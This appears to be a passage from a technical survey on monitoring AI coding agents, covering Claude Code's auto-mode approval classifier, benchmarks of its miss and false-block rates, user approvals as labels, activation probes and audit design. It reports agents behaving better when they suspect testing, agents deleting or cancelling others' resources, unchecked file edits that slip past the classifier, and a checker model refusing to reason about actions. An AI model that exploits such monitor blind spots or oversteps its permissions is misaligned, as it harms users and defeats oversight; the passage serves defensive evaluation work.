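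An agent may also act differently if it suspects it is being tested. If it behaves better than usual, the measured base rate will be too low and the developer will collect too few failures. A classifier trained on artificial scenarios could learn to recognise their file names, much as the driving classifier learned to react to red trees. Rerunning real requests in a sealed copy of the user's project reduces both problems.

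Evidence from real use is harder to turn into a rate. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly. A model labelled 622 of them as destructive. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so developers can use the collection to learn which failures to look for, but not how common they are.

### Classifiers that approve or block actions

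Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a classifier's decisions. In November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Edits to files inside the project and actions that only read data go ahead without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again and reasons before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

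The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions. The reasoning step cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 from real sessions. Because the set is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 8% to 30%. The 52 actions also exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed, because each was one that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later.

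About half of these blocks would be correct if 0.5% of actions were dangerous, as in the driving example, but only about 17% would be if the rate were 0.1%. In a session with 200 harmless actions and independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is 55%. This is tolerable because, after a false block, the agent usually only has to try again.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

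Two independent tests focused on this kind of mistake. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete files or code branches. Each request had a definite list of permitted targets, but many requests didn't identify them clearly. Yang and colleagues later used the same requests to test newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The table compares the results for Claude Code.

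| Test of auto mode | Unacceptable actions | Misses | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |

The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to their workload, in which they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Part of the gap came from actions that the classifier never checked. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unacceptable actions it did check. Overall, auto mode blocked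 19% of the unacceptable actions and 20% of the acceptable ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was wrong. One would expect such similar rates if the transcript doesn't contain the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

### Missing rules and missing facts

Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unacceptable actions in their three sets of runs broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier result. They then submitted the recorded actions to nine models, without running the commands, and varied the information each model received. The table gives the share of unacceptable actions that the models approved.

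| Information available to the model | Original request | Request with the rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and commands | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus the commands' results | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus each target's owner and other current details | 59% | 1% |

Knowing that a file belonged to someone else helped only when the request included the rule that other people's files were off limits. With that rule included, the extra facts removed most of the remaining errors. Stating the rules also reduced the share of acceptable actions that were blocked, from 25% to 9%.

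These findings expose a weakness in the design of auto mode. Its classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't see most command results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. But a command to cancel a job may identify the job only by number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. When the models had the rules but not the results, they approved 60% of the unacceptable cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also see the results.

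Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company did not reliably reduce misses. They rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the new model refused to answer when asked to reason about an action, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, so a developer who looked only at recall would have wrongly concluded that the new model had better judgement.

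Codex's checker rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. Even with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, usually because their effects were limited or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these as misses. But under the cost-based rule, approving a doubtful action can be reasonable if undoing it is less trouble than asking.

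The rules helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an unacceptable action in 384 runs. A sentence can be enough to give these agents the missing information, whereas a car may need a new sensor. But the researchers took their rules from the answer key, and a user who writes rules in advance will leave some out.

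### Users' approvals as labels

Many user approvals are habitual, which makes them unreliable as training labels, even though they take no extra work to collect. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. To test how reliable approvals are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the software and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

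Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Obvious dangers are also easier for a classifier to catch than the ambiguous requests in the independent tests.

Refusals are unreliable labels too. Suppose 100,000 requests include 500 dangerous commands. At the testers' rate, users would refuse 68 of those. But if users refuse 3% of all requests, or 3,000, then about 98% of their refusals are of safe commands. A user may refuse a safe command because they prefer a different approach, which is the equivalent of action mismatch noise.

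Treating approved actions as unlabelled is therefore safer than treating them as acceptable. The simplest correction for unlabelled data divides the predicted refusal rate by the share of failures that users catch. This doesn't work well here because that share falls by more than two-thirds during a long session. A developer could estimate the share separately for early and late requests, or use only the early ones.

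Combining a user's verdict with a model's also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Testers had refused 15% of the 937 planted commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The two tended to overlook the same commands, whereas the usual methods of combining labels assume independent errors.

### Verdicts from models and experts

Models can label far more transcripts than people can. UK AISI used one to label both whole runs and single actions, and checked its labels against cheats people had found by hand. UK AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cheats. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat its model flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover cheats the model missed.

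Ji and colleagues asked a person to check 50 of their grader's labels, and the person agreed with 44. The grader came from the same company as the agent, but it had the list of permitted targets, which the agent lacked. Without such a list, a grader that reads the same transcript has the same blind spot, even if it comes from another company. With the original requests, the models that Yang and colleagues tested approved between 29% and 87% of the unacceptable actions.

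The person or model assigning the final labels should therefore have information that the agent did not, such as the user's account of what they wanted or a record of what the command changed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids graders by using tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, where a program can detect whether the agent took them. These labels are reliable, but they cover only the kinds of cheating that the planted opportunities allow.

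Labels for single actions are more useful than labels for whole runs, because the classifier has to assess each command before it takes effect. *ToolSafe* (2026) provides a benchmark with a safety label for each step, whereas some earlier benchmarks labelled only complete runs.

### Predicting failure from a partial transcript

Another group of methods predicts whether the whole run will fail, which usually means that the result is unfinished or wrong. This is different from predicting unacceptable actions, because an agent can fail a task harmlessly or complete it by deleting a colleague's data.

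In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a simple classifier predicted later failures from features of the agent's first search, such as how many words the question shared with the result. The experiment included some deliberately corrupted search results, so the classifier may partly have detected the corruption.

Other methods use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the transcript. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three small models playing a crafting game and using a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each combination of model and task. After one round, the probes could already predict many failures, while a classifier that saw only the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance. Stopping runs that seemed likely to fail reduced the amount of generated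 text by up to 60%, with thresholds set so that 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish.

A failure predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on one and nine times on the other. A predictor that assigns each attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives them all the same risk.

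They found the same pattern in 80,036 recorded runs of a coding agent. A predictor based only on how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, predictors based on the early part of the transcript mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and probes were also weak. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks that were absent from training, but the probes could still have learned what hard tasks have in common.

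The agent's own uncertainty doesn't help much early in a run either. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), confidence only weakly predicted the outcome before the final step. At that step, it was 15 percentage points higher than earlier in the run if the answer was right, and 6 points lower if the answer was wrong.

Recognising a risky task is still useful, since a blind-spot classifier also flags types of situation. An agent can use such a prediction to decide whether to ask before it starts, but not to tell whether one attempt is going worse than another at the same task.

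### From probe scores to alarms

A probe can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict when a small agent would carry out instructions planted in the results it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

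Thresholds also transferred poorly. Two monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If each of ten independent safe attempts has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A developer should therefore set the threshold using whole tasks, and needs at least 59 independent safe tasks to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, too few to show even a 10% rate, so the system set no threshold.

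Probes are also limited to what is in the transcript because, as Gao points out, the activations are calculated from the text the model has read and contain no additional information about the outside world. In the deletion example, a probe could learn that such deletions are risky, perhaps from fewer examples than a classifier that reads the text would need, but it couldn't learn which folder is irreplaceable.

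### Which earlier remedies carry over

Dangerous states are much easier to create for a coding agent than for a car. A developer can copy a project into an isolated container, let the agent delete anything, and inspect the damage. This makes it practical to judge uninterrupted runs and randomly chosen states, which would be unsafe or unrealistic on a road. However, the copy may leave out other users and outside services.

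Weaker agents can again supply failures. At Gray Swan's rates, finding 100 runs with cheating would take about 160 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12,500 of GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer still has to check that the two models cheat in similar ways. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that failing runs were easier to recognise in weaker agents, so a predictor's accuracy on weaker agents may overstate its accuracy on stronger ones.

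The original method for correcting labels needs several labels for each observation, but two real transcripts are almost never identical, so the developer has to give the same transcript to several reviewers or group similar transcripts and accept some error in the grouping. SMOTE can't be applied directly either, because it interpolates between examples and there is no meaningful halfway point between two commands. Adjusting the threshold works as before. When splitting the data, the developer should keep all attempts at the same task on the same side of the split, and preferably everything from the same project.

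Audits of approved actions become more important as automatic approval spreads, because users no longer judge most of those actions. Auditors can use auto mode's two decisions to choose which actions to audit. Assume again that 0.5% of 100,000 checked actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's published error rates, the classifier would miss 85 of the 500 dangerous actions, and a random audit of approved actions would find about one miss in every 1,170. But 52 of the 85 misses would be among the roughly 8,100 actions that the quick decision flagged and the reasoning step then approved, so auditing only those actions would find about one miss in every 156.

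The other 33 misses would be among actions that the classifier never flagged, so part of the audit should still be random. The audit should also include edits to project files, which don't reach the classifier and accounted for 51 of the 115 misses in the test by Ji and colleagues.
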